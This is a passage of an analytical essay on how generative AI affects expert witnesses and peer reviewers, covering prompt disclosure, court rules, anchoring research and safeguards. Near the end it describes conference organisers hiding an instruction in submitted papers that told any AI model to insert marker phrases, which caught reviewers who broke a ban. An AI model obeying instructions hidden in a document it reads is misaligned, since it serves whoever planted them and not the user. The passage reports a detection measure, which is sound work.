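Melissa Weberman, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, made a better argument for privacy. She told Clark that some people use AI "almost like Google", and that lawyers have never expected to hand over what they type into Google. Mayer Brown similarly worries that parties will demand every discarded query and half-finished chat, and calls the legal precedent for the May order thin. According to CLF, the only case Farrish cited on this point was about ordinary evidence rather than experts.

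The order departs less from earlier practice than this suggests. Appeals courts had already required Chevron's experts to hand over personal notes and e-mails with other experts. A prompt that determines what an expert will read is at least as informative as those. Disclosure is also a small burden for experts who save their prompts as they work, and becomes a serious one only if they have to reconstruct them a year later.

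CLF may not be able to reconstruct the prompts at all. In August 2025 it said that no "experimental prompts" had been stored. In December Kaurov swore that he had not kept a complete log. By June 2026 CLF maintained that no log existed in any form. Minerva26 points out that Microsoft's service may keep prompts temporarily to look for abuse, so CLF would have to ask Microsoft too, but any temporary copy from spring 2025 is very likely gone.

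Shell has an advantage over most parties in this position because it owns the documents. It can search its own archive for memos that would have helped it and ask Oreskes why her report omits them. It still won't know whether she read such a memo and thought it unimportant or never saw it, which are very different criticisms of a historian. Shell could also run several differently worded prompts over the same files. If they all returned much the same documents, the missing prompt wording would matter little.

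### Does draft protection cover a chat?

Kaurov used prompts to choose documents, so the order does not settle what happens when an expert drafts the report itself in a chat. Farrish's request was broad enough to cover that case, since he asked for "any artificial intelligence prompts and/or queries" that the team had used in producing the report. But The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026) describes the dispute as narrow, and both judges' reasoning was about choosing documents, so neither had to decide whether a chat can be a draft.

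Suppose Dr Hall has one long chat with a model while she writes her report for the hospital. She asks it for studies of how fast breast tumours grow and has it calculate how wide the tumour was in March. She types her conclusion in rough notes and asks for a clear paragraph. Then she writes, "Make this more convincing for the hospital," and the model adds that dense breast tissue could have hidden the tumour.

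Under Oliver's reasoning, the patient's lawyer should be able to see the first request, because it helped decide what the expert read. The lawyer should probably be able to see the calculation too, because it is part of the expert's method. It is less clear whether the lawyer should see the paragraph, because text meant for the report looks like a protected draft, even in a chat window. The New York court that protected an expert's draft calculations might also protect the paragraph.

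Her request to make it more convincing is a harder case still. The request most resembles a comment in the margin of a draft, though it isn't itself part of the report. A judge could reasonably treat it either as part of the draft or as an expert's private note, which courts have often made experts disclose. The separate protection for messages to a lawyer does not apply.

The purpose of the rule suggests that the patient's lawyer should see the draft the expert wrote with a model. The committee that wrote the rule protected drafts to make it easier for lawyers and experts to work together, and when an expert writes with a model and no lawyer takes part, there is no such collaboration. But the text of the rule protects drafts regardless of who helped write them, and judges usually start with the text.

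Protecting the whole chat from disclosure would be perverse, because the other side would learn how the model had searched but not that it had supplied the argument about dense tissue, which was its larger contribution. A federal court that read the rule this way might also have kept the jury from seeing the 3M engineer's instruction to show his client "0% at fault", because it was a request for a draft. It would be better to protect the drafts but require experts to disclose their instructions and any reason or fact that first came from the model. Separating these would be awkward in a chat that mixes them, but still easier than asking an expert to remember, months later, which ideas were hers.

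It is harder to decide what an expert must disclose when a lawyer helped with the prompts. Courts have tended to protect prompts that lawyers write for their own investigations. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes an order that kept lawyers' prompts private if no testifying witness had used them, but let the other side see prompts that lawyers had given to investigators or to the client's witnesses. Suppose the hospital's lawyer e-mails Dr Hall a prompt and she pastes it into the model. The e-mail is a protected message, but the prompt is now part of her method. The order suggests that the patient's lawyer should get the prompt. However, it depended on what witnesses had said in their testimony, and another judge might decide differently because messages between lawyers and experts have special protection.

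### Ask first, declare later, or wait for a request

Other courts have tried to settle such questions in advance, and the Supreme Court of New South Wales went furthest. Its Practice Note SC Gen 23, as in effect from February 2025, forbids experts to use generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report without the court's prior permission. An expert who gets permission must say which parts relied on AI, name the program and version, keep records, and attach an account of how they used it, including the prompts. Tools that only correct spelling or grammar are exempt.

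An expert who has to ask first, and knows the prompts must go into the report, will save them, which CLF's case shows is a practical advantage. Asking first also lets a judge refuse a bad idea before anyone has spent money on it. But the rule is aimed at writing. A team like Oreskes's, which uses a model to choose documents and then writes every word itself, could argue that it had not used AI to prepare the report's content. The New South Wales rule is clearest about drafting, while the American order is clearest about research. Australia's Federal Court has its own practice note on generative AI, in force since 16 April 2026, and Bits of Blocks points out that it also applies to witnesses.

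England and Wales do not yet require experts to disclose how they used AI. In its interim report of February 2026, the Civil Justice Council proposed that experts should explain how they had used AI to prepare their reports. According to Mondaq's *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI*, the Council treated administrative uses such as transcription separately. The Council changed the proposed disclosure in its final report in October. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026) reports that experts would have to declare AI use where it has "generated or influenced the substantive content" of the report. They would have to give enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence properly.

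The Council wants stricter rules for ordinary witnesses, who would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Legal Futures explains that the aim is to get their evidence in their own words. Experts can draw on other people's work, so it makes sense to let them use AI as long as they say how. Lawyers would not have to declare their use of AI in written arguments, because they are already responsible for the accuracy of what they sign.

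The change from February to October spares experts from reporting every trivial use of AI. But they must now judge whether AI influenced them, rather than report what they did, and the autocomplete experiments suggest that people are bad at judging this. Dr Hall could honestly sign the October declaration without mentioning the model's figure of 10, because she probably believes that her own figure of 16 came from the studies.

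Lawyers have a different difficulty with the word "influence". Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports their concern that even routine preparation and research might count. A test based on influence may therefore lead cautious experts to disclose too much and confident ones too little. A list of tasks would be easier to apply, because an expert can reliably say whether she used a model to find sources, summarise records, calculate, or draft or criticise an opinion, without having to decide what effect it had.

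The committee that writes the civil procedure rules still has to adopt the Council's proposals. But in November 2026 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who was deputy chair of the group behind the report, told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI now, advice that So describes as in line with the Council's recommendation. English experts can follow her advice without a new rule, and those who do will have records if a judge later asks for them.

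American courts have mostly decided who may see an AI chat after a dispute has arisen, based on who wrote the prompts and why. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts Privilege and Discovery* (2026) describes a criminal defendant who created 31 documents on a public AI platform without his lawyer's direction. The judge held that the documents were not protected. Courts have given more protection to people who represent themselves in civil cases, since they are doing a lawyer's work. Experts fall into neither group. Florida has taken another approach. Under a rule in force since June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing vouches that the legal authorities in it exist, but does not have to say whether they used AI.

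| | What triggers disclosure | What the expert must provide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Using generative AI to draft or prepare any part of the report | A request for permission, then the program, version and prompts | In force since February 2025 |
| England and Wales | AI that generated or influenced the report's substance | A declaration detailed enough for others to test the evidence | Recommended in October 2026 |
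| US federal courts | Usually a request from the other side | Whatever the judge orders, such as the prompts that selected documents | Depends on the case; Oliver's ruling does not bind other judges |

The American approach lets a judge fit the order to the facts, but it depends on someone suspecting that the expert used AI. Shell knew to ask because Oreskes had disclosed her use of AI in the report. An expert who said nothing might have kept the prompts private without any argument about notes or search terms, so the approach can leave experts who disclose worse off than those who don't.

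### Would experts own up?

Experts have reason to fear that disclosure will count against them. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors that differed only in whether they mentioned AI. People rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic. This happened even when the doctor used AI only for administration. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran thirteen experiments covering professors, analysts, designers and others. In all of them, people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. Trust was still lower when disclosure was compulsory.

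Neither paper tested expert witnesses in front of a judge, who would hear the expert explain what the AI had done. Attitudes may also soften as more people use AI in their own jobs, and Schilke and Reimann found a weaker penalty among people who liked technology. But the hospital's lawyer will not want to risk a penalty, so given two equally good experts, she may prefer the one who has no AI use to disclose.

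Schilke and Reimann also found that trust in people fell more when somebody else exposed their use of AI than when they admitted it. Whether an expert gains by hiding it therefore depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that disclosure lowers an expert's credibility by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 25. A purely selfish expert will then disclose only if the chance of exposure is above 10 ÷ 25, or 40%, because below that, hiding loses fewer points on average. The chance might well be that high for someone whose report contains false citations, but not for an expert who checked every source and rewrote every sentence.

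Courts can give experts more reason to disclose their use of AI. If a lawyer asks every expert about it under oath, a dishonest one has to lie to hide it, which is a much bigger step than leaving a line out of a report. A rule that experts must keep their AI chats also makes it suspicious to have none. Judges could make honesty less risky too, by not holding the mere use of AI against a witness, as the judge in *Ferlito* did when he let the axe expert testify.

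Even a willing expert may be unable to disclose every use of AI, because so much ordinary software now has it built in. Nobody could log every search summary and suggested word, and a court that demanded this would get long declarations that no one would read. It seems more sensible to focus disclosure on the times an expert deliberately gave a model a task in the case, and to accept that some influence from ordinary software will go unrecorded.

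### What a reader can do with a disclosure

Disclosure helps only if the person who receives it can use it. The best-known evidence that this is difficult comes from research on conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of jars of coins that they could see only briefly from a distance, using suggestions from advisers who had a better look. Some advisers were paid more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The advisers who were paid more for high estimates suggested about $20 on average when they kept this incentive secret, and about $24 when they had to disclose it. The estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but by too little, and their estimates were less accurate than without the disclosure.

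The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. An expert who discloses that she used AI could likewise feel freer to rely on it, though nobody seems to have tested this. The effect may well be smaller, because she has no similar reason to exaggerate the model's answer.

The estimators' difficulty applies more directly, and it is worse with AI because the estimators knew that the advice was likely to be too high. A judge who reads that Dr Hall used a model to search for studies doesn't know whether the model made her opinion too favourable to the hospital or the patient, or improved it. The judge might reasonably discount the opinion, trust it more or ignore the disclosure. Donovan's account of the Shell ruling carries a notice that he researched and drafted it "with assistance from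 ChatGPT", which is honest but doesn't show readers which sentences to check.

A detailed disclosure is more useful because the reader no longer has to guess how much to discount the expert's opinion. If Dr Hall attaches her prompts and the list of studies the model returned, the patient's expert can run a separate search and look for what is missing. If she records that her estimate was 20 before she saw the model's 10, the patient's lawyer can ask why she moved to 16. The Civil Justice Council was therefore right to ask for enough detail to test the evidence. But detailed disclosure mainly helps a party whose expert has time to do that testing, and a patient with little money may get 350 pages of chat logs and be unable to pay an expert to read them.

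Knowing that someone will read the prompts may also change how experts work. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided it when they would have to disclose it. The academics who opposed draft protection made much the same argument from their own experience as witnesses. An expert who expects to attach every prompt is unlikely to ask for a report showing that her client is blameless. She might instead ask for it in a second, private chat, but she would then have to lie about it under oath.

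Disclosure can also reveal that two experts consulted the same model, which questioning one expert about their opinion would not. If Dr Hall and the patient's expert both declare that they asked the same model how fast the tumour grew, the judge can see that their agreement on 80 days may be worth little more than one opinion. For this to work, each expert has to name the model and say which points it helped with, and someone has to compare the two declarations. Neither party has much reason to do that when the shared figure suits them both, so the judge would have to do it.

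## Which other safeguards from evidence law carry over?

Most of evidence law's other safeguards for an expert's independence put pressure on people, so they can limit an AI model's influence only through the people who use it.

### Signing, questioning and punishing

English experts sign a statement about their duty to the court. It can help an honest expert resist a lawyer, but it helps much less when nobody is asking her to change her opinion. Dr Hall could sign it honestly even though the model's figure moved her estimate from 20 points to 16. The statement would be more useful if it also covered actions she can vouch for, such as writing down her own estimate on 3 March, before asking any model.

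The duty includes admitting ignorance, which a model may also make harder. In an experiment described in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the second figure only to 7%, although it made them more willing to override the advice. A sense of duty might have a similar effect, making experts more careful but not much more willing to say that the evidence can't settle a question. Dr Hall could list in the statement any question she would have left open without the model.

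Cross-examination exposed the engineer in *Numatics* because he could not explain the report his side's lawyers had written. An expert can now use a model to learn each step of an argument and practise answering hostile questions, so a fluent answer in court is weaker evidence of her own reasoning than it used to be. The patient's lawyer would learn more by changing a fact, such as by asking how wide the tumour would have been in March if it had been 14 mm wide in November instead of 20. An expert who understands the calculation will say 7 mm, but one who has memorised it may not be able to answer. No study seems to have tested how well such questions work.

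Jurors respond to what cross-examination reveals. Knowt's *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations* summarises an experiment in which William Thompson and Nicholas Scurich showed courthouse jurors a simulated trial about bite marks. The jurors found the prosecution's expert less credible if the expert admitted seeing irrelevant information that could cause bias, or admitted that the analysis was subjective. But an expert can't admit that a model steered her if she doesn't know it did.

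Exclusion and orders to pay costs deter people only from faults a court can detect. After *Kohls*, experts have good reason to check their references, but little added reason to think for themselves. Judges could penalise missing records instead. In *Trigon*, Judge Payne planned to assume that the deleted drafts would have hurt the side that deleted them, and a judge could assume the same about a deleted chat. The other side would not have to prove that the model had changed anyone's mind, and an honest expert could avoid the penalty by saving her chats.

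### Neutral experts and joint meetings

A court can avoid partisan experts by appointing its own. According to Robertson's *Blind Expertise* (2010), many people have proposed this for the United States, but it raises legitimate concerns about accuracy and has never caught on there. One obvious concern is that a sole expert who makes a mistake has no opponent to point it out. AI makes this worse, because a neutral expert can take a wrong growth rate from a model as easily as a partisan expert can, and the court will hear no other figure. If courts appoint more experts, they should let each party's own adviser inspect the expert's prompts and repeat the analysis.

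Courts can also bring opposing experts together. They can order the experts to meet before the trial, and they can hear concurrent evidence, which lawyers call hot-tubbing. The experts then testify side by side, and both the judge and the experts can ask questions. This gives lawyers less control over what the experts say and lets an expert challenge a weak step in another's reasoning immediately.

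The nearest evidence on joint meetings comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015) gave a panel of 12 scientists an invented burglary case and asked for the probability that the defendant had used a certain stairwell. The scientists each answered alone, then exchanged answers and reasons anonymously. After two rounds, all 12 had the right answer. The researchers then gave the problem to members of scientific societies and received 580 usable responses. Without seeing the panel's answer, people gave wrong answers 88% of the time, and seeing it reduced their errors.

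The panel's result is encouraging, but the problem had a mathematical solution that one member could prove to the rest. In the larger experiment, people did better partly because someone told them the answer, and they might have followed a mistaken panel too. The panellists also began with separate answers, whereas two opposing experts who have just read the same model's answer may have little to correct in each other. Opposing experts should therefore exchange the views they held before consulting a model, and state where each agreed figure came from. If both got a figure from the same model, the judge could ask for a source that neither found through it.

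### Writing down one's own view first

Forensic scientists have a method for protecting a first judgment. A fingerprint examiner compares a smudged mark from a crime scene with a suspect's clean print. An examiner who has already seen the clean print may find matching details in the smudge that aren't there. To prevent this, *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson, Meissner and four co-authors, 2015) proposed linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyses the mark and records the result before seeing the suspect's print.

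An earlier version of the procedure let examiners change anything afterwards, as long as they documented it. Dror and colleagues objected that documenting a biased change does not remove the bias. They wanted examiners to record their initial confidence, and suggested limits on later changes. An examiner could easily justify revising a tentative judgment, but revising a confident one might require a second examiner to look at the mark blind. A later version starts with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* applies this version to experts who assess witnesses' statements, and CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a worksheet that helps laboratories order information this way.

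Fingerprint examiners also have to guard against a machine's influence, because a computer searches the database and scores each possible match. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a service that is considering hiding the scores and shuffling the list, so that examiners can't tell which print scored highest. Nobody yet knows how much this would help.

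An expert who consults a language model can follow the same order by recording her own answer first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's answers along with each X-ray, and the other eight gave their own answers first. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had answered first. The gap was only two percentage points for findings that needed urgent care.

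Answering first had disadvantages. The radiologists who did so changed their minds in only 5% of their disagreements with the AI, although it was more accurate than they were. On the findings with the clearest right answers, they did better than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and worse when it was right (94% against 96%). In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's view first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first, though their overall scores did not clearly differ.

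A first judgment also doesn't stop people from moving towards a number they see later. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) gave people a high or low figure either before or after some background information, then asked for an estimate. On its scale, 0 means the estimate equals the figure and 1 means it is as far from the figure as the truth is. People scored 0.51 if they saw the figure first and 0.68 if they read the background first, so the figure influenced both groups. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues had answered alone first, yet on average they moved 51% of the way to the AI's estimate.

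Having an expert record her view before she consults a model probably protects her reasoning only a little. The record is more valuable as evidence of how much the model changed her view.

Having experts answer before they see the AI's output may also make them less likely to make the same errors. Fogliato and colleagues measured agreement among radiologists on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.49 among those who answered first and 0.55 among the others. The groups were small, and some of the extra agreement was on correct answers.

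Courts should probably not copy the limits on changing a recorded opinion. A fingerprint examiner shouldn't find new details in a smudge because she has seen the suspect's print, but an expert may have good reason to change her view if a model leads her to a study she had missed. The radiologists already changed their minds too rarely. Requiring a written reason for each change would be better. The expert also has to record her view before a model chooses what she reads, or that view will already reflect the model's choices. Even then, a dated note can't prove that she hadn't privately consulted a model beforehand.

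### Hiding the client from the expert and the model

Robertson proposed a different way to reduce bias, in which an intermediary would choose a qualified expert and pay for a review of the case without revealing which side wanted it. Murrie and Boccaccini's allegiance experiment suggests that this should help, since merely believing that they worked for one side changed experts' scores. But Wong and colleagues found no advantage from blinding when they compared blinded participants with others who thought they were working for the prosecution or the defence, though they did find a modest allegiance effect. The probability puzzle they used may have been a poor test, because most people got it wrong whichever side they were on.

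Jurors find blinded experts more persuasive. Robertson and Yokum, in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (2012), showed 275 mock jurors a staged malpractice trial. A blinded expert doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called the expert, and shifted damages by more than $100,000. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* also found that deliberating juries thought blinded experts more credible. These findings give parties a reason to pay for blinding, but they are not evidence that blinded opinions are more accurate. Jurors might trust a blinded expert even if the expert had copied an opinion from a model.

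Hiding the client from a model is far easier. Dr Hall can open a new chat, leave out the lawyer's letter and ask her question without naming the parties or hinting at an answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such hints by giving 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight models, with and without a physician's notes. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average than they did without the notes. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

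Hiding one's view from the model also has a drawback. When the notes contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, though partly because they repeated what they had read. Lopez and colleagues found that telling a model the physician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones, in all three models they tried. Dr Hall could ask the neutral question first, then present her theory as one she doubts.

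Even with a neutral prompt, an expert knows who is paying her and can choose the answer she likes. Litigants use a similar trick when they consult several experts and use only the most helpful one, which the law professor Jonah Gelbach calls "expert mining". *The problem of biased experts, and blinding as a solution* discusses his suggestions, such as telling the jury how many experts the party consulted. An expert can mine a model much more cheaply by running the same prompt twenty times, so she should record every run.

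Neutral prompts could also make opposing experts' errors more alike. If the hospital's expert and the patient's expert each hint at the answer they want, the model may err in opposite directions, and the disagreement will attract attention, but if both ask neutrally, they may get the same wrong answer. Neutral prompts still seem worth using, because a court shouldn't have to rely on two biases cancelling out, but they don't make a second opinion independent.

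### Does it help to ask several models?

An expert might try to catch one model's mistakes by asking others. In *More Isn't Always Better*, published in March 2026, Tsuchiya and Baba tested advice from several AIs on 348 online workers. Across 50 cases, each worker predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. Workers answered each case alone, saw the AIs' advice, then gave a final answer. The advisers were simple prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

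In the main experiment, with 260 of the workers, people did better with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, their final answers were right 73.7% of the time with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the typical score was 68% with three and 64% with one. Five advisers were no better than three. For the other 88 workers, the researchers gave three advisers faces, names and a conversational tone, which made no clear difference to accuracy.

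Unanimous advice was hard to resist, even when it was wrong. The figures below show how often people who started with the right answer kept it when at least two of their three advisers were wrong.

| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

One dissenting answer kept many people from following a mistaken majority. With five advisers, a single dissent also made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer on questions about reoffending and dating. But a three-to-two split left people less confident and no more accurate than they had been alone.

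The participants were lay people doing quick tasks, and an expert with weeks to work may be harder to sway. But the models she consults may also be less useful than the study's programs. The researchers deliberately chose programs whose predictions varied, whereas the leading language models share many errors and will more often be wrong together. An expert who asks three models should read the reasons given by any that disagrees before she counts how many agree. If all three agree, she should look for evidence outside the models.

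### A damages expert follows the rules

Suppose a faulty oven causes a fire that closes a bakery for six months, and the bakery sues the manufacturer. The bakery's accountant, Ms Rao, has to estimate its lost profit. From the records, she calculates a loss of £28,000 a month, or £168,000 for the six months. The loss after reopening is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many months sales will take to recover. The bakery has just reopened with sales at half their normal level. If sales rise steadily, the shortfall will average a quarter of normal during the recovery, so each month of recovery will add £7,000 to the claim.

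Before hiring Ms Rao, the bakery's lawyer asks whether and how she intends to use AI, as Mosby (2026) advises in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*. The lawyer also leaves the owner's estimate out of the instructions. Ms Rao reads the accounts and searches the trade literature without an AI model. She then writes a dated note recording her estimate of ten months, her low confidence in it and her reasons, and sends it to a colleague to keep.

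She then opens a new chat and asks how long a bakery's sales take to recover after a six-month closure. She doesn't name the parties, and she asks for evidence of both shorter and longer recoveries. She runs the question five times and also asks a second company's model. Every answer is about four months. She opens the study the models cite and finds that it covers restaurants that closed for only a few weeks. A longer closure probably loses more customers, so she settles on six months, records why, and saves all the chats. Her total falls from £238,000 to £210,000.

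The manufacturer's accountant, Mr Lund, takes the same steps. He writes seven months in his first note, gets four from the models, and settles on five. The accountants exchange their first notes before they meet, and see that each has moved two-thirds of the way to the models' figure of four. This gives them a reason to ask whether the restaurant study applies at all, and to look for records from shops that closed for longer. If they had compared only their final figures, they would probably have split the difference at five and a half months.

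If the extra work takes Ms Rao six hours at £250 an hour, it costs £1,500, less than 1% of the claim. That would be disproportionate in a dispute over £5,000, where a dated first note and the saved chats might have to be enough. Writing the note should add little time, since the radiologists who gave their own answer first took about as long as the others.

Some influence will still remain. Ms Rao knew who was paying her when she wrote down ten months. Mr Lund may have read the four-month figure earlier in an article written with a model's help. The accountants may also find no better evidence and settle on five and a half months anyway. If the recovery takes eight months, the bakery will receive £17,500 too little, even though both experts followed every step honestly.

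### Safeguards for one expert at a time

The table shows how much each safeguard, once courts have adapted it, is likely to help against a model's influence. The ratings are judgments, because experiments have tested only a few of these combinations.

| Safeguard | Own authorship | Own reasoning | Impartiality | Independent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement of the steps taken | Some | Some | Little | None |
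| Cross-examination with changed facts | Little | Good | Some | Little |
| Penalties for missing records | Some | Some | Some | None |
| Court-appointed expert | None | None | Good | None, and no opponent to find the error |
| Joint meeting after exchanging first views | None | Some | Some | Some |
| Recording one's own view first | Some | Some | Little | Some |
| Blinding the expert | None | None | Some | None |
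| Neutral prompts | None | Little | Some | None, and possibly harmful |
| Asking several models | None | Little | Little | Little |

The last column is weak because most of these rules apply to one witness in one case. They can even make a shared error harder to find. If Ms Rao deleted her chats and the judge excluded her evidence, the court would have only Mr Lund's five months, which the same models had influenced.

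Judges can guard against errors that two experts share. Itiel Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025) describes an April 2024 ruling in which an Oregon court barred prosecutors from telling the jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusion, because the second examiner had known that conclusion before starting work. Similarly, if two experts consulted the same model, a judge could let both testify but not let anyone present their agreement on the model's figure as confirmation.

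Even that would correct the error in only one case. Suppose forty bakeries sue in forty courts, and accountants in each case estimate how long sales take to recover. If the accountants' errors were independent, some bakeries would receive too much and others too little, but the average award would be about right. If a model's four-month figure has influenced all the accountants, nearly every bakery will receive too little. Each judge will see only one case, in which two careful experts almost agree.

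## What protects expert judgment outside the courtroom?

Each judge in the bakery cases hears from two accountants, and each side's lawyer would gain by finding a mistake. Most expert advice gets much less scrutiny. Nobody cross-examines the scientist who recommends rejecting a paper, the panel that decides how doctors should treat insomnia, or the specialist who reports that a scan is clear. These settings have their own checks, and a few work much like those in court.

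### Scientists who review each other's papers

Before publishing a paper, scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to judge it. The best evidence on how AI affects this review comes from ICLR and ICML, two large AI conferences that publish full papers and are as prestigious as many journals. Three or four reviewers usually write separate reviews of each paper and score it. The authors then reply, and the reviewers can read one another's reviews and change their scores. A more senior researcher, the area chair, recommends whether to accept the paper.

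The ICLR conference tested an AI assistant for its reviewers in late 2024. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly chose about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive the assistant's feedback (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the assistant pointed out vague criticisms, rude remarks and questions that the submitted paper already answered. The researchers designed it not to suggest new ideas and did not show it the reviewer's scores.

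Reviewers who got feedback revised 26.6% of their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the group that got none. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. For a sample of reviewers who had taken up most of the suggestions, two researchers comparing the versions blind preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Yet the feedback did not clearly affect how much scores changed on average. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

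This resembles the help that *Manning* allowed lawyers to give, because the reviewers had already formed their opinions and the assistant helped them express those opinions. But the assistant sometimes went further. After one reviewer complained that a paper tested its method on only one kind of visual task, the assistant suggested two questions for the authors. The reviewer pasted in both word for word, including "What unique challenges would arise in those domains?" The authors could not tell that a model had written the questions, because only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see the feedback.

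Many peer reviewers use AI without being invited to, though estimates differ because they count different things. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) searched for words that language models use unusually often, and concluded that 27% of reviews at ICLR 2025, and 49% of the area chairs' reports, contained a substantial amount of AI text. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used labels from an AI detector that classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated.

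Reviewers who use AI give weak papers higher scores. Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper and found that reviewers who used AI scored it about a quarter of a point higher on a ten-point scale. Most of the difference came from papers that another reviewer had rated poorly. The researchers also had GPT-4o write reviews by itself, and it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. Reviewers who used AI still distinguished good papers from bad ones to some extent, so they were probably not just copying a model's score.

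The effect on the variety of reviews is harder to judge. In the real ICLR reviews, Baumann and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews of different papers were only slightly more alike than other reviews (0.486 against 0.467, on a scale where identical texts score 1). The difference was much larger when they had AI systems write several reviews of each of 60 papers. The AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Some of the similarity was only in phrasing, since "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews for 22% of papers. But the gap between AI and human reviews widened when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, so the AI reviews probably shared objections too.

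None of this proves that AI made reviewers more generous, because reviewers in a hurry may be both more likely to use AI and less likely to look for flaws. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning some reviewers and papers at ICML 2026 to one of two rules. One rule banned AI models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. The choice of rule made almost no difference to scores, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%.

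However, the experiment compared rules, and many reviewers broke them. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted using one in a way it did not allow. A detector classified only 52% of the reviews under the ban as human-written. More reviewers probably broke the ban than admitted it, but the detector was probably also often wrong, since detectors tend to mistake polished human writing for AI text.

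The looser rule closely resembles the advice that experts should record their own view first. In ICML's example of good practice, reviewers write down the paper's strengths and weaknesses and their overall judgment outside the AI tool, and only then use a model to polish the review. ICLR relied on disclosure in 2026. Its reviewers had to say if they used a language model, and they remained responsible for whatever it produced.

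ICML also punished reviewers who broke the ban. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any AI model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers that 398 of those reviewers had submitted. The organisers admit that the trick is easy to avoid and may catch only people who paste in a model's answer. Like a false citation in an expert's report, the planted phrases can reveal that the writer used AI.

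A paper's authors come closest to cross-examining its reviewers. They know the work better than anyone and will object to criticism that makes no sense. But they have no reason to complain about undeserved praise, which seems to be the more common error in reviews written with AI. An area chair might notice that two reviews make the same points, but reviewers also influence each other without AI. Studies cited in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) found that few reviewers change their scores after the first round, and those who do tend to move towards their colleagues. Conference organisers are better placed than any judge to spot duplicated opinions, because they can compare thousands of reviews at once.

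### Panels that answer in rounds

Doctors often must choose a treatment before research has settled which one works best. A professional body may then ask a panel of experts to agree on recommendations through the Delphi method, which researchers first developed to forecast new technology. Each panellist answers a questionnaire alone and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the panellists can revise their answers in the next round. After two or three rounds, the panel typically declares a consensus on any statement that at least 70 or 80% of panellists accept. The scientists who solved RAND's burglary puzzle used much the same method.

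Anonymity keeps an eminent professor from dominating the panel, but the method also needs the first answers to be independent. Suppose 12 sleep specialists estimate what percentage of patients a new drug will help, and the true figure is 30. Working alone, they give answers from 15 to 50, with a middle value of 31. The wide range shows the facilitator that the panel is unsure. Now suppose they all first read an AI summary that gives a figure of 45, and each moves 40% of the way towards it. Their answers run from 27 to 48, with a middle value of about 37, so the panel looks more certain even though it is further from the truth. The next round may make this worse, because a specialist who was nearly right may raise their answer after seeing that most colleagues gave a higher figure.

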